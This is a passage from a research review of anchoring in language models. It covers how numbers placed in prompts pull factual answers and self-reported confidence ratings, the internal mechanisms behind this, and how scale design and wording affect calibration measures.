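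Selectivity is near zero both when a model copies every number, because both indices are close to 1, and when it knows the answer, because both are close to 0. The two indices therefore need to be reported separately. The "reliable" number in this experiment was always wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a model that trusted it would have given worse answers than one that relied on its memory. Selectivity thus measures sensitivity to the label, and a high value can accompany a large error. The six configurations that Jhang tested did not respond uniformly to the two labels.

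Borjigin, Hermann and colleagues published the benchmark *AnchorBench* in August 2026. According to Jhang, it separates plausible anchors from irrelevant ones and varies how the anchor enters the prompt. Both distinctions matter for evaluators. For example, a model has more reason to treat a figure as evidence if it appears in a retrieved document than in an example answer, even if it is equally irrelevant in both.

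### When the model already knows the answer

An anchor has little effect when the model can recall the answer. Jhang therefore planned to use the ten development questions to check whether each model already knew the true values. GPT-6.1 Sol and both settings of Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash knew too many of them, so Jhang dropped the formal anchoring tests for those configurations and reported their results only descriptively. The small index for GPT-6.1 Sol may therefore reflect what the model knows, and it is weak evidence of how the model would respond to an anchor on a question it could not answer.

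In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) asked gpt-oss-120b general-knowledge questions and matching questions about invented commodities. The median anchoring index was 0.000 on the general-knowledge questions. On the invented quantities, it ranged from 0.90 to 1.01, so the model essentially returned the anchor.

The pattern held in all six conditions that Bose tried. Telling the model it was in a study of anchoring did not reduce the effect and may have increased it slightly, from 0.95 to 1.01 when the prompt assigned no personality. Describing the model as agreeable or sceptical made little difference. In 3 to 4% of the answers about invented quantities, however, the model rejected an implausibly small anchor and gave an estimate many orders of magnitude higher.

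In the invented-quantity test, the anchor was the only information in the prompt, so returning it was arguably rational. Someone who has never heard of a commodity and reads one number in connection with it has nothing better to go on. Bose called the result mechanical in earlier drafts, but now gives this explanation the same weight as extreme anchoring. The explanation does not apply to Qwen3-8B in Jhang's experiment, because Jhang told the model that the number was random.

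People usually anchor when they have partial knowledge. Someone who vaguely remembers that Africa has about fifty countries can still be pulled toward a suggested number such as 10 or 65. Bose did not find this pattern in gpt-oss-120b, but the questions covered only well-known or invented facts, so they could not test partial knowledge. Bose has not yet run questions of graded difficulty, which would test it.

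A simple calculation shows how knowledge can distort comparisons between models. Suppose that a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and ignores the anchor on those, and that the pull on the remaining questions is $w$. The average index is then

$$\overline{\text{AI}} = (1-k)\,w.$$

The average pull across all questions is 0.06 for a model that recalls 90% of the answers and has a pull of 0.6 on the rest, but 0.08 for a model that recalls only 20% and has a pull of 0.1 on the rest. The second model looks slightly more prone to anchoring, although anchors shift its answers far less when it has to estimate.

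An average anchoring index can hide a few large failures. If gpt-oss-120b had ignored the anchor on 48 of Jhang's 50 questions and nearly copied it on the other two, its average index would have been about 0.04, the same as if every answer had moved slightly toward the anchor. An evaluator would want to distinguish these cases, because the first would mean that the model is unreliable on the questions where it lacks knowledge.

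### Why studies reach opposite conclusions

Much of the disagreement between studies comes from how well the models know the answers. SynAnchors used questions chosen to be unfamiliar and found anchoring in every model, while Bose used general-knowledge questions and found none. Bose also cites a 2026 study by Antonio Pagliaro of eleven biases in eight models, which found only weak anchoring on factual quantities.

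The anchoring index also depends on how far the anchor is from the truth. Jhang's anchors were all within a factor of 1.5 of the truth, so a model with only a rough idea of the answer could not have ruled them out. An absurd anchor, like the impossible stair counts in Cheek and colleagues' study, is easier to reject, and its index is smaller even when it moves the answer just as far. Comparing indices between studies that placed their anchors differently is therefore risky. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.46 on SynAnchors and the newer Qwen3-8B scored 0.95 in Jhang's experiment, but the anchors, many of the questions and the formula differed, so this is not evidence that the newer generation anchors more.

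Not every study finds that stronger models anchor less. Jhang contrasts the SynAnchors results with those of Lou and Sun, who found persistent anchoring in the stronger GPT models they tested. Most published results also come from models that are at least one generation old. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 were among the most capable models in SynAnchors, but GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 are far more capable. The small anchoring indices of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 are the better guide to how current models handle factual questions, though those two models may simply know more of the answers.

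Small decisions about the experiment can also change the result. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, ran anchoring experiments on nine models in 2,430 specifications, which varied the system prompt, the anchor's distance, how the prompt delivered it, the question's content and the treatment of outliers. The anchoring indices ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. A researcher could have picked three models from different companies and reported consistent human-like anchoring, making the finding look robust even though most other specifications gave different results. Similarly, in Pagliaro's study, uncertainty from the wording of the prompt was larger than statistical uncertainty for most of the biases covered.

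This range is compatible with real anchoring in models, because the specifications varied in question difficulty, anchor plausibility and model size, all of which influence the effect. But a single index from a single prompt deserves little trust unless the researcher fixed the prompt in advance, as Jhang did. Agreement across different designs is therefore more valuable. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested several cognitive biases in seven models, and anchoring was the only one that went in the same direction as in humans overall, though that result rests on only five anchoring questions.

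### From facts to self-reports

None of these experiments asked a model about itself. Whether their results apply to self-reports depends mainly on which kind of factual question those reports resemble.

A self-report is like a question about an invented commodity in that the model has no stored answer to recall. A model may have learned the height of Mount Everest from thousands of documents, but no document states how confident it is in the answer it has just given, or how happy it is in the current conversation, so it has to produce a number on the spot. If the lack of a stored answer makes anchoring more likely, self-reports should be more exposed than facts, and a model's good record on general knowledge would not show that its self-reports are reliable. A model can be certain that Paris is the capital of France and still have no particular reason to report a confidence of 97 instead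 of 93.

The comparison is imperfect because a model asked about an invented commodity has only the anchor to go on, while a model asked for its confidence may have other relevant information, such as the probability it gave to its answer. That information could make the rating less sensitive to the anchor, as partial knowledge does for people. But Kumaran found at best a moderate correlation between answer probability and verbal confidence, so this protection may be weak in many cases. Self-knowledge also gave people no clear protection in the maze study.

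Habit could have the opposite effect, because a model that always gives the same number, as Gemma 4 31B nearly did in Kumaran's study, will resist most anchors. Its index would be close to zero. For factual questions, an index that low often means that the model has the right answer, but for self-reports it may only mean that the model tends to give the same number. An evaluator therefore needs to check separately whether the ratings vary with what they are meant to measure. Even for facts, a low index may not show that the answer is right. *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models* (Owusu and Feldman, 2026) found that resistance to anchors goes with a model's confidence and not with its accuracy.

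Another part of Jhang's study, closer in format to a confidence rating, gave several models word problems that stated three percentages and asked them to calculate a fourth. On a scale from 0 to 100, 14 of Qwen3-8B's 32 answers matched one of the three stated percentages, and its average error was about 33 points. The sample is small, and a match does not prove that the model copied the number. Still, the result suggests that a model that has trouble calculating a percentage may give one from the prompt instead, and confidence prompts often contain several.

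Researchers who repeat these experiments with self-reports will have to choose the anchors differently. Jhang set them at multiples of the true answer, but a mood rating has no known true value, and 1.5 times a confidence of 90 is 135, which is off the scale. Jacowitz and Kahneman's percentile method doesn't need a true value, but it fails if the model gives 95 nearly every time, because both anchors would then be 95. In that case researchers have to choose two fixed numbers, such as 60 and 80, and use the same pair for every model.

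The logarithmic index also has two problems on a bounded scale that the ordinary index does not. It gives a move from 2 to 4 the same weight as a move from 40 to 80, and it is undefined for a rating of 0, which Martorell and Bianchi's mood scale allows.

Labeling a number as random is easy to do with self-reports. A researcher can tell the model that a random-number generator produced 60, then ask whether its confidence is higher or lower than that. Labeling a number as reliable works for confidence, where measured accuracy on similar questions is real evidence, but not for mood. It is hard to say what would count as a reliable outside source on how happy a model is, and a prompt citing a supposedly reliable one might come across as an instruction to agree. If the rating then moved, the researcher could measure the shift but would have no standard for judging whether it was reasonable.

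## Why does a number in the prompt move a model's answer?

A model might move toward a number because it tends to repeat tokens it has already seen, because the number makes nearby values more probable, because it treats the number as a hint, or because it learned from text by people who anchor. For example, a self-report prompt might mention 70 and ask how confident the model is. Telling the model that the 70 is random should remove the effect if the model treats the number as a hint, but not if the model copies it.

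### Copying

Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) measured how far five models with up to 13 billion parameters favour tokens from the prompt in *Llama See, Llama Do*. They put a short text before a factual question and compared the logits of possible answers (the raw scores that are converted into probabilities) with and without it. The logits of words in the added text rose even when the words were random. For example, "Promotion" became a more probable answer to a question about the colour of a mango's flesh. Such words normally had a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, and including them in the prompt could make them 10 to 100 times more probable.

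The researchers then looked for the attention heads responsible. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 of them. For questions about capital cities, switching off 36 heads removed most of the effect. With all heads on, mentioning a wrong capital raised its average rank among possible next tokens from about 1,757th to about 38th. With the 36 heads off, its rank rose only from 1,707th to 1,290th. Other kinds of question involved partly different heads, so there may be no single set to switch off for ratings.

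Copying does not weaken as models grow, at least up to 13 billion parameters. In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) found that a random word's logit rose by 0.82 in a model with 111 million parameters and by 1.97 in one with 13 billion. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that whole sentences from the prompt also become more probable, even when they are wrong answers to the question. A completed example such as "Score: 8" might therefore make that whole line more probable.

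A short calculation shows what copying would do to a rating. Let $p$ be the probability of the anchor before it appeared in the prompt, and suppose that its appearance multiplies its odds by $k$ and leaves the relative odds of all other answers alone. The average rating then moves toward the anchor by a fraction

$$w = \frac{p(k-1)}{1+p(k-1)},$$

which is the strength of pull $w$ from the simple model in the first section. A logit boost of 1.97 corresponds to a $k$ of about 7. If 70 already had a probability of 5%, the average moves 23% of the way to 70. If it had a probability of 0.1%, the average moves only 0.6% of the way. The same tendency to copy can therefore look like strong anchoring on one question and none on another.

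### Nearby values

If a prompt contains the number 70, pure copying would make the model more likely to answer 70, but it would not make 69 more likely relative to 40. If anchoring also works through the size of the number, 69 should become more likely relative to 40 too, because it is closer to 70.

*Anchors in the Machine* comes close to testing this. For each question, it scored every whole percentage from 0 to 100 and computed the probability-weighted average. Changing the anchor from 10 to 65 raised that average by 7.17 points in the median model, an anchoring index of about 0.13. But the anchors were among the 101 answers, so copying alone could have produced the rise. A cleaner test would leave out the anchor and check whether the remaining probabilities still shift toward it. Anyone with access to a model's probabilities for each digit could do this for a mood rating from 0 to 9.

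A number in the prompt may make nearby answers more probable, though "nearby" may depend on digits as well as size. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) found that models' judgments of how similar two numbers are blend numerical distance with the number of digits one would have to change. For example, 70 is numerically closer to 69 than to 20, but it differs from 69 by two digits and from 20 by only one. If anchoring follows the same blend, a 70 in the prompt could make an answer of 20 slightly more probable, an effect we would not expect in people.

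### A hint

A number can also carry information, or seem to. Niu and colleagues found that a related fact in the prompt sometimes helped a model answer correctly. Llama-3.1-8B favoured "love" and "football" as completions of "In Argentina, people speak the language of", but favoured Spanish when the prompt first mentioned that Russia's main language is Russian.

Kukreja and colleagues found that this kind of influence weakens as models get larger, while copying gets stronger. A false statement such as "The capital of Germany is Munich" raised the wrong answer's logit by 9.69 in the smallest model but only 2.30 in the largest. They suggest that larger models are better at suppressing claims that conflict with facts they have stored. That would explain why newer models are less affected by anchors on familiar facts, but it gives little reason to expect the same of self-reports, where a model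 has no stored answer for the anchor to contradict.

The hint explanation fits judge models well. Kapetanovic and colleagues showed their judges only earlier scores that were below the pass mark, so the judges may have responded to learning that the text had failed, not to the number. The explanation fits Qwen3-8B poorly, because that model nearly copied Jhang's anchors even when the prompt called them random.

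### Imitation of people

In pretraining, the long first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text written by people. People anchor, so a model that predicts their text well might anchor too. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) gives this idea some support. It scored models on a range of cognitive biases and found that models with the same pretraining had more similar patterns of bias than models with the same instruction data, which is used later to train models to follow requests.

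But models also learn to copy during pretraining, so this result cannot separate the two explanations. Imitation also doesn't explain why Qwen3-8B anchored far more strongly than people usually do, or why GPT-3, which was also trained on human text, did not show the human pattern.

A model could also imitate more narrowly, by recognising a famous experiment and giving the answers it has read about. *Anchors in the Machine* excluded the original question about African countries from its totals for this reason.

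### Confidence protects, accuracy does not

Owusu and Feldman asked what predicts whether a model will resist an anchor. They tested six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 50 factual questions from experiments on people. Two were base models, which have had only pretraining, two were instruction-tuned, and two were distilled, meaning they were trained on the outputs of the larger reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

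One question asked how old Mahatma Gandhi was when he died. The researchers computed each model's probabilities for nine possible ages from 64 to 79, first with no anchor and then after the sentence "The slot machine stopped on 64" or the same sentence with 79. A model's certainty was the highest probability it gave to any of the nine ages without an anchor. Its accuracy depended on how close its average answer was to the truth. The measure of susceptibility was total variation distance, the share of probability that moved from some answers to others:

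$$\text{TVD} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |P(y_i \mid \text{control}) - P(y_i \mid \text{anchor})|.$$

More certain models moved less, and a one-standard-deviation increase in certainty was associated with a fall of about 0.04 in the distance. Accuracy made no detectable difference once the researchers accounted for certainty ($p = 0.48$), so confidently wrong models moved about as little as confidently right ones. The main results held when the researchers expanded the set to 99 questions.

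Copying predicts much the same pattern. Suppose a slot-machine sentence multiplies the anchor's odds by seven. If the model initially gives all nine answers equal probability, the anchor's probability rises from 11% to 47%. If the model initially gives 92% to one other answer and 1% to each of the rest, the anchor's probability rises only from 1% to about 7%, whether or not the favoured answer is true. A confident model's answer may therefore move less because of this arithmetic, even if the model cannot recognise the number as irrelevant.

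Post-training made the relation between certainty and resistance more consistent. Certainty hardly predicted resistance across the two base models combined, while the relation was significantly steeper in the instruction-tuned and distilled models. Within each base model, certainty did predict resistance, but only marginally for Qwen. The combined result may be weak because the same level of certainty goes with different amounts of resistance in the two base models.

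High anchors also moved the probabilities more than low ones, as Jacowitz and Kahneman found in people. Part of this may reflect instability. The instruction-tuned models' average answers moved toward a high anchor on 78 to 86% of questions but toward a low anchor on only 50 to 64%, and chance would give 50%.

For self-reports, what matters is how certain the model is about the rating, not about the answer being rated. These results suggest that a model should be easy to anchor if it spreads its probability over confidence ratings of 85, 90 and 95, or over several mood ratings. An evaluator could check this by recording the highest probability the model gives to any digit in the unanchored control and testing whether it predicts how far the anchor shifts the rating.

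The stronger effect of high anchors may not extend to models' self-reports. A model that usually rates its confidence at 95 out of 100 can raise that rating by only five points, so a low anchor could move the rating much further.

### Following an anchor through a model

All the evidence so far comes from comparing prompts and outputs, apart from the experiment that switched off attention heads. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) looked for the internal route by which an anchor affects an answer, using the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

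The researchers turned 100 factual questions into multiple-choice questions with nine options, including the correct answer, a low anchor and a high anchor. One question had a correct answer of 27 days and anchors of 15 and 49. The prompt began with a sentence about a slot machine that contained one of the anchors, and the model had to reply with the letter of an option. The model therefore couldn't choose an anchor just by repeating its number, and had to connect the number with the option that contained it. The researchers also varied the order of the options, since models can favour particular letters or positions.

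The control prompt replaced the slot machine's number with a string of Xs of the same token length, so every later token kept its position and the researchers could compare the two runs token by token. This control is stricter than deleting the sentence, which would also change the prompt's length and topic. But because the Xs are not a number, the comparison cannot fully separate the effect of seeing 49 from the effect of seeing any number.

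To measure the pull, they took the logit of the correct option minus the logit of the anchor option:

$$m = \text{logit}(\text{correct}) - \text{logit}(\text{anchor}).$$

When $m$ falls, the anchor option becomes more likely relative to the correct one. After a low anchor, $m$ falls by an average of 1.28 for Qwen2.5-7B, which cuts the odds of the correct option against the anchor option by a factor of about 3.6.

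Owusu and colleagues next looked for the parts of the model that caused the fall. In activation patching, researchers run a model on two prompts, save its internal activations, and then copy one activation from one run into the other. If the output changes a lot, that activation matters. A model has too many connections to test each one this way, so they used a faster approximation, which multiplies the difference between the two activations by the output's sensitivity to that activation. They ranked the connections by this score and called the top-ranked set a circuit.

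They tested the circuit's faithfulness because a high rank does not prove that a circuit matters. They ran the control prompt, kept the circuit's activations, and replaced all the others with activations from the anchored run. Faithfulness is the share of the original gap in $m$ that remains. If $m$ is 3 in the control and 1 with the anchor, a circuit that keeps it at 2.8 has a faithfulness of 0.9. The recovery score in the table averages faithfulness over circuits of increasing size. Random sets of connections scored 0.25 to 0.33, where 0.25 is the lowest possible score.

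| Model | Shift in average answer, low / high anchor | Change in $m$, low / high anchor | Recovery score, low / high anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.112 / +0.134 | −1.28 / −2.29 | 0.971 / 0.965 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | −0.141 / +0.202 | −3.69 / −7.10 | 0.962 / 0.966 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.035 / +0.042 | −0.12 / −0.31 | 0.936 / 0.971 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −0.063 / +0.023 | −0.78 / −1.41 | 0.915 / 0.953 |

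The first column of numbers gives the shifts as fractions of the range of options. When the anchors mark the ends of that range, adding the sizes of the two shifts gives an approximate anchoring index. This index is about 0.25 and 0.34 for the Qwen models and below 0.1 for the Llama models. The high anchor changed $m$ more than the low anchor did in all four models, but it moved the average answer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct less.

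Ranking connections produced the high recovery scores, while ranking whole components, such as attention heads, produced scores of only 0.36 to 0.71. The anchor's influence therefore seems to pass through particular connections, and there is no obvious "anchoring component" to remove.

The model processed low and high anchors through mostly the same connections. When each circuit contained 5% of the connections, the low-anchor circuit shared about two thirds of its connections with the high-anchor circuit, and each circuit worked well for the other anchor. This suggests that the model has a general mechanism that favours whichever option matches the number, rather than separate mechanisms for raising and lowering estimates. But $m$ compares only the correct option with the anchor option, so the experiment could have missed a separate mechanism that affects nearby values.

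Circuits transferred less reliably between base and instruction-tuned models. When tested on low anchors in the base model Qwen2.5-7B, that model's own circuit with 5% of the connections had a faithfulness of 0.917, while a circuit of the same size from the instruction-tuned version scored only 0.291. A fix that works on one version of a model might therefore fail after further training.

### Early or late layers?

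A model processes text in a series of layers, 28 in these Qwen models and 32 in the Llama models. Huang and colleagues had concluded that anchoring is shallow, meaning it happens mainly in the early layers. They traced ten questions from SynAnchors through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They added noise to the model's representations of selected words, then restored the original activations one at a time and measured how far the output recovered. Restoring the activations for the anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" helped only before the middle layers. The model's own reply of "Higher" or "Lower" barely influenced its estimate.

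Both studies found that the most important connections in Llama started in early layers. They differ on Qwen, where Owusu and colleagues found that these connections started in the middle and late layers. Shallow anchoring therefore isn't a general property of language models.

Even for Llama, the early-layer result may be weak evidence of where the pull arises. Once attention heads have carried information from the anchor's position to later positions, restoring the anchor's own activation has little effect, and the same would be true of many words in a prompt. Huang and colleagues also measured recovery of the whole output, while Owusu and colleagues measured the competition between two particular answers.

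Neither study traced a self-report, and both used models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. The effect also depended on the number of answer options. Low and high anchors both moved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average answer in the expected direction on 66% of questions with nine options, but on only 2% with two. A circuit for choosing among nine lettered factual answers may have little in common with the mechanism that produces a self-reported confidence of 85.

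### Is anchoring unavoidable?

Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026), in *Bias by Necessity*, claim to prove that any language model that reads from left to right must anchor. In such a model, each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. When an anchor $a$ comes before a question $q$, attention carries some information from the anchor into the model's processing of the question. From this they conclude that the answer $\hat{y}$ must contain information about the anchor:

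$$I(\hat{y}; a \mid q) \geq I_{\min} > 0.$$

Mutual information here measures how much the answer reveals about the anchor when the question is already known. For a typical model with 32 layers, the estimated minimum is 3.2 nats (units of information).

The minimum of 3.2 nats cannot be right in general, because an answer cannot contain more information about the anchor than the anchor's own entropy. If the anchor is either 10 or 65 with equal probability, that limit is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 nats. Reaching 3.2 nats would take at least 25 possible anchors, even if the answer identified the anchor every time. Wu and colleagues call their figure a rough estimate, but a minimum above the possible maximum points to an error in the derivation.

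The proof also assumes that information entering the model must reach the answer, but later layers can cancel or discard it. The theorem's assumptions allow a model that attends to the anchor in every layer but always answers 7. They also require only that some token attends to some earlier token, which need not be the anchor.

Even a valid proof of this kind would not establish anchoring. Wu and colleagues define anchoring as an estimate that rises when the anchor rises. Mutual information has no direction, so a model that gave lower estimates after higher anchors would also satisfy the theorem. Vaccaro found such reversals. The argument also does not depend on left-to-right processing, because a model that processed text in both directions would still have the anchor in its input.

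Wu and colleagues' experiments show that anchoring was common in the models tested, but cannot show that it is inevitable. They report anchoring in 12 models, all at least a generation old, with GPT-4 anchoring on 42.3% of trials and Claude 3 on 38.7%. In one of their two experiments on people, anchors had more influence when they came before background information than after it. They report an effect of 0.52 standard deviations, within their predicted range of 0.35 to 0.55, but the means and standard deviations they give imply an effect of about 0.79, above that range.

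A weaker version of the claim is reasonable, because any text in a prompt can influence the output and training doesn't guarantee that a model will completely ignore an irrelevant number. But the argument doesn't establish a minimum size for the effect. gpt-oss-120b also reads from left to right, yet its answers barely moved toward the random numbers in Jhang's experiment.

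## Do stated confidence levels follow the scale and examples in the question?

Researchers have changed confidence questions by moving the ends of the scale, making it finer or coarser, rewording the request and replacing numbers with words. All of these changes can alter a model's answer, but few can show whether the answer moved toward a number in the prompt, because most also change what the numbers mean.

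### Calibration and telling right from wrong

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 90% of the answers it marks 90 are correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). With answers grouped into bins by stated confidence, ECE is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by the number of answers in the bin. In the study by Dai and Wang, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 for 68.4% of questions, but only 79% of those answers were right. If these answers had their own bin, they would account for 0.684 × 0.21, or about 0.14, of the model's total ECE of 0.15.

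ECE becomes unreliable when ratings cluster like this. On one set of questions, GPT-5.2's ratings had an ECE of 0.082 with equal-width bins and 0.051 with bins holding equal numbers of answers.

A low ECE also doesn't mean that the ratings are useful. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, simulated a rater that gave every answer a confidence of 0.5 when half the answers were correct. Its ECE was 0.00, but its AUROC was 0.50, which means its ratings were no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones.

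An anchor could therefore improve calibration while making the ratings less useful. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 78% of the time. If a prompt contained the example "80" and the model copied it every time, its ECE would fall from 0.15 to 0.02, but its ratings would be no help in deciding which answers to check.

Token probabilities are better than stated numbers at telling right answers from wrong ones. In Kumaran's tests of four models without step-by-step reasoning, the AUROC was 0.62 to 0.80 for the rescaled answer probability and 0.51 to 0.68 for the stated number. The stated number was better at predicting a later step, in which the model saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or reply "I don't know". The median AUROC gap between predicting this choice and predicting correctness was 0.20 for the stated number and only about 0.02 for the answer probability. Stated confidence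 may therefore partly measure how ready the model is to stand by its answer, which isn't what most evaluators intend to measure.

### When the model forms its confidence

A number in the question can only affect what the model computes after reading it, so its effect on confidence depends on when the model forms that confidence. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, studied this timing mainly in Gemma 3 27B. Their prompt showed a question and the model's earlier answer, asked for a confidence class, and ended with a colon, after which the model gave its rating.

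When the researchers copied activations at the line break just after the answer from a low-confidence trial into a high-confidence one, the model's stated confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. The reverse swap raised it. Both changes were larger than those from swaps between trials with similar confidence. Swaps at the final colon had the same effect, but only in later layers.

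Gemma processes text from left to right, so it processes that line break before it reaches any request for a rating. The information about confidence stored there therefore exists before the request, and the model retrieves it when it answers. This makes the stored information a good candidate for the target quantity, which is the model's confidence before anyone asks about it.

An example of 85 after the answer cannot change the stored information, but it could change how the model turns that information into a number. An example before the answer could affect both. The experiment contained no anchors, so this only shows where an effect could occur. The stored information also accounts for only part of the stated confidence. When the researchers scrambled the answer and restored just the activations at the line break, the original confidence returned only partly.

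### Raising the lower end to 60

Suppose a model's confidence is three quarters of the way from none to certain. On a scale from 0 to 100, it should answer 75. On a scale from 60 to 100, where 60 means no confidence, it should express the same confidence as 60 + 0.75 × 40 = 90.

Rescaling both answers to run from 0 to 1 removes this difference, because (90 − 60)/40 is 0.75 again. If the rescaled answers differ, the model did something other than follow the new scale. The table shows three possibilities.

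| What the model does | Answer on 0–100 | Answer on 60–100 | Rescaled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the scale | 75 | 90 | 0.75 and 0.75 |
| Repeats its usual number | 75 | 75 | 0.75 and 0.375 |
| Follows the scale, but moves 20% of the way to the lower end | 60 | 84 | 0.60 and 0.60 |

The last row shows a weakness of the test. The model's answers are pulled toward the lower end of both scales, yet they match after rescaling. If $x$ is the true confidence from 0 to 1 and $w$ is the strength of the pull, the rescaled answer is $(1-w)x$ on any scale, because the anchor moves with the scale. Rescaling can therefore show whether a model adjusts its answers to the ends of a scale, but it can't detect a pull toward one end that is equally strong on every scale.

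The second row is also ambiguous. A model that gives 75 on both scales may be ignoring the instructions, or it may be treating 75 as a 75% chance of being right, in which case 0.375 would understate its confidence.

Dai and Wang tested six models on confidence scales starting at 0, 20, 40 and 60, using 3,136 questions about general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. Raising the lower end to 20 made little difference, but raising it to 60 made the answers bunch near the top. The middle 90% of GPT-5.2's answers covered 12.4% of the scale from 0 to 100, or about 12 points, but only 7.2% of the scale from 60 to 100, or about 3 points. Neither repeating its usual numbers nor following the new scale explains this, since the spread would have been about 12 points in the first case and about 5 in the second. The bunching near 100 also shows no sign of a pull toward 60. The paper doesn't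 report average confidence on each scale, so we can't tell how far the answers moved.

The ratings also became less informative. Dai and Wang measured this with meta-d′, a statistic from perception research that compares how often right and wrong answers receive confidence above a threshold, such as 0.9 after rescaling. If 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones are above it, the corresponding points on a normal curve are 0.84 and −0.25, and meta-d′ is the difference, 1.09. Dividing meta-d′ by a related measure of task performance gives an efficiency score, which is 1 if the ratings use all the available information and 0 if they carry none. Changing the scale from 0–100 to 60–100 lowered GPT-5.2's efficiency from 0.92 to 0.69, and efficiency fell significantly for all six models.

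Part of that decline may come from the threshold. An answer of 95 is above the 0.9 threshold on the usual scale, but on a scale from 60 to 100 it converts to 0.875, which is below it. If a model kept answering 95, its most common rating would therefore switch from high confidence to low. The narrower spread doesn't depend on any threshold, though, so some of the loss of information is probably real.

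### Round numbers

The models favored round numbers even when the scale did not end on one. On a scale from 0 to 73, 76.8% of GPT-5.2's answers were multiples of five, compared with 94.2% on the usual scale. If the answers had been evenly spread, about 20% would have been multiples of five. On a scale from 3 to 38, the share was between 58% and 68% for every model. Some models also often gave numbers outside that scale, and the smaller Qwen3 model gave one clearly outside it 21.2% of the time.

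Dai and Wang also used a scale from 0 to 97, and the results help to explain the many 100s on the usual scale. On the new scale, 93.8% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers were multiples of five, so at most 6.2% can have been 97. There should have been a lot of 97s if Gemini were simply copying the top of the scale. The smaller Qwen3 model gave 100 for 55.8% of questions on the usual scale, but at most 7.2% of its answers on the new scale can have been 97.

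These models were therefore not just copying the upper end of the scale, but they weren't following the scale closely either, since 97 now meant absolute certainty. The result doesn't prove that printing 100 has no effect. If printing a number multiplies its odds, as in the copying account, it will raise the probability of 100, which is already a likely answer, much more than that of 97, which probably isn't.

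Dai and Wang call 100 a particularly strong "anchor", meaning a number that answers gather around, whether or not it appears in the prompt. Part of their evidence is that efficiency fell slightly for every model when the scale stopped at 97. They suggest that answers gather around round numbers because these are common in training text. In support, they show that two open models assign most of their probability to multiples of five, and that this closely matches how often the models answer with them. But a model's answers are drawn from those probabilities, so the match is expected and doesn't show where the preference came from.

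### Finer and coarser scales

Dai and Wang compared scales from 0 to 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and added a seventh model for this test. Average efficiency was 0.70 on the scale from 0 to 5, rose to 0.82 on the scale from 0 to 20, and fell to 0.76 on the scale from 0 to 100. Efficiency was highest on the scale from 0 to 20 for every model. Accuracy on the questions changed by less than one percentage point.

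On general-knowledge questions, GPT-5.2's confidence ratings were more varied with 21 options (0 to 20) than with 101 (0 to 100). The ratings had an entropy of 2.85 bits on the scale from 0 to 20, about as much variety as seven equally common answers would give, and 1.48 bits on the scale from 0 to 100, equivalent to about three.

The exact ranking of the scales is less certain because the threshold affects them differently. With a threshold of 0.9, only the top answer counts as high confidence on the scales ending at 5 and 10, while two answers count on the scale ending at 20 and ten on the scale ending at 100. AUROC would avoid this problem because it needs no threshold. Coarser scales might still be a useful remedy, but this experiment can't show that they reduce anchoring, because replacing 100 with 20 changes a printed number, the meaning of every answer and the set of available answers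 at the same time.

### Wording and format

Changing the confidence question affects the rating much more than changing how the model is asked for its answer. Xia and colleagues tested eleven models with seven versions of the confidence question. The versions asked for a number up to 1, 10 or 100%, used the words "probability", "confidence" or "certainty", or offered 13 verbal expressions, with or without letters to choose from. After they converted every rating to a scale from 0 to 1, ratings of the same answer had an average standard deviation of 0.087. When they reworded only the request for the answer, the average standard deviation was 0.014.

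Some of the 8.7 points comes from converting words to numbers. The researchers counted "Almost Certain" as 0.95, so a model that went from 100% to the strongest verbal expression would appear five points less confident. Ratings were more consistent when only the scale or the key word changed than when words replaced numbers, and models with up to 32 billion parameters were less consistent than larger ones. The researchers measured consistency with correlations, which would not detect a shift of the same size in every rating.

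An average can also hide very unstable ratings. In one example, Xia and colleagues asked a Mistral model with 123 billion parameters which element has the symbol Ti, wording the instruction to answer in ten different ways. The answers all meant the same thing, but the model's confidence was 1.00 five times and 0.00 five times.

Ratings also depend on whether the answer is presented as the model's own or the user's. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed models multiple-choice questions with an answer already filled in, either in the model's turn of the conversation or in the user's. They repeated this for all four options, so most of the "own" answers were wrong and the model had not necessarily chosen them. They measured confidence as the probability of the word "true" when they asked if the answer was correct,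 as a percentage, and as a choice from seven categories between "very low" and "very high".

| Format | Extra confidence in "own" answers, average of six open models | Extra confidence in "own" answers, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 15.8 points | 7.6 points |
| Percentage | 18.1 points | 11.2 points |
| Verbal categories | 26.8 points | 22.2 points |

The effect varied a lot between models. With percentages, it was 35.4 points for Qwen3-30B but only 1.5 for the larger of two Llama 3.1 models. The question also changed slightly, from "your answer" to "the answer", so the position of the answer may not explain the whole difference. The percentage moved by 18 points on average even though the scale was identical in both versions.

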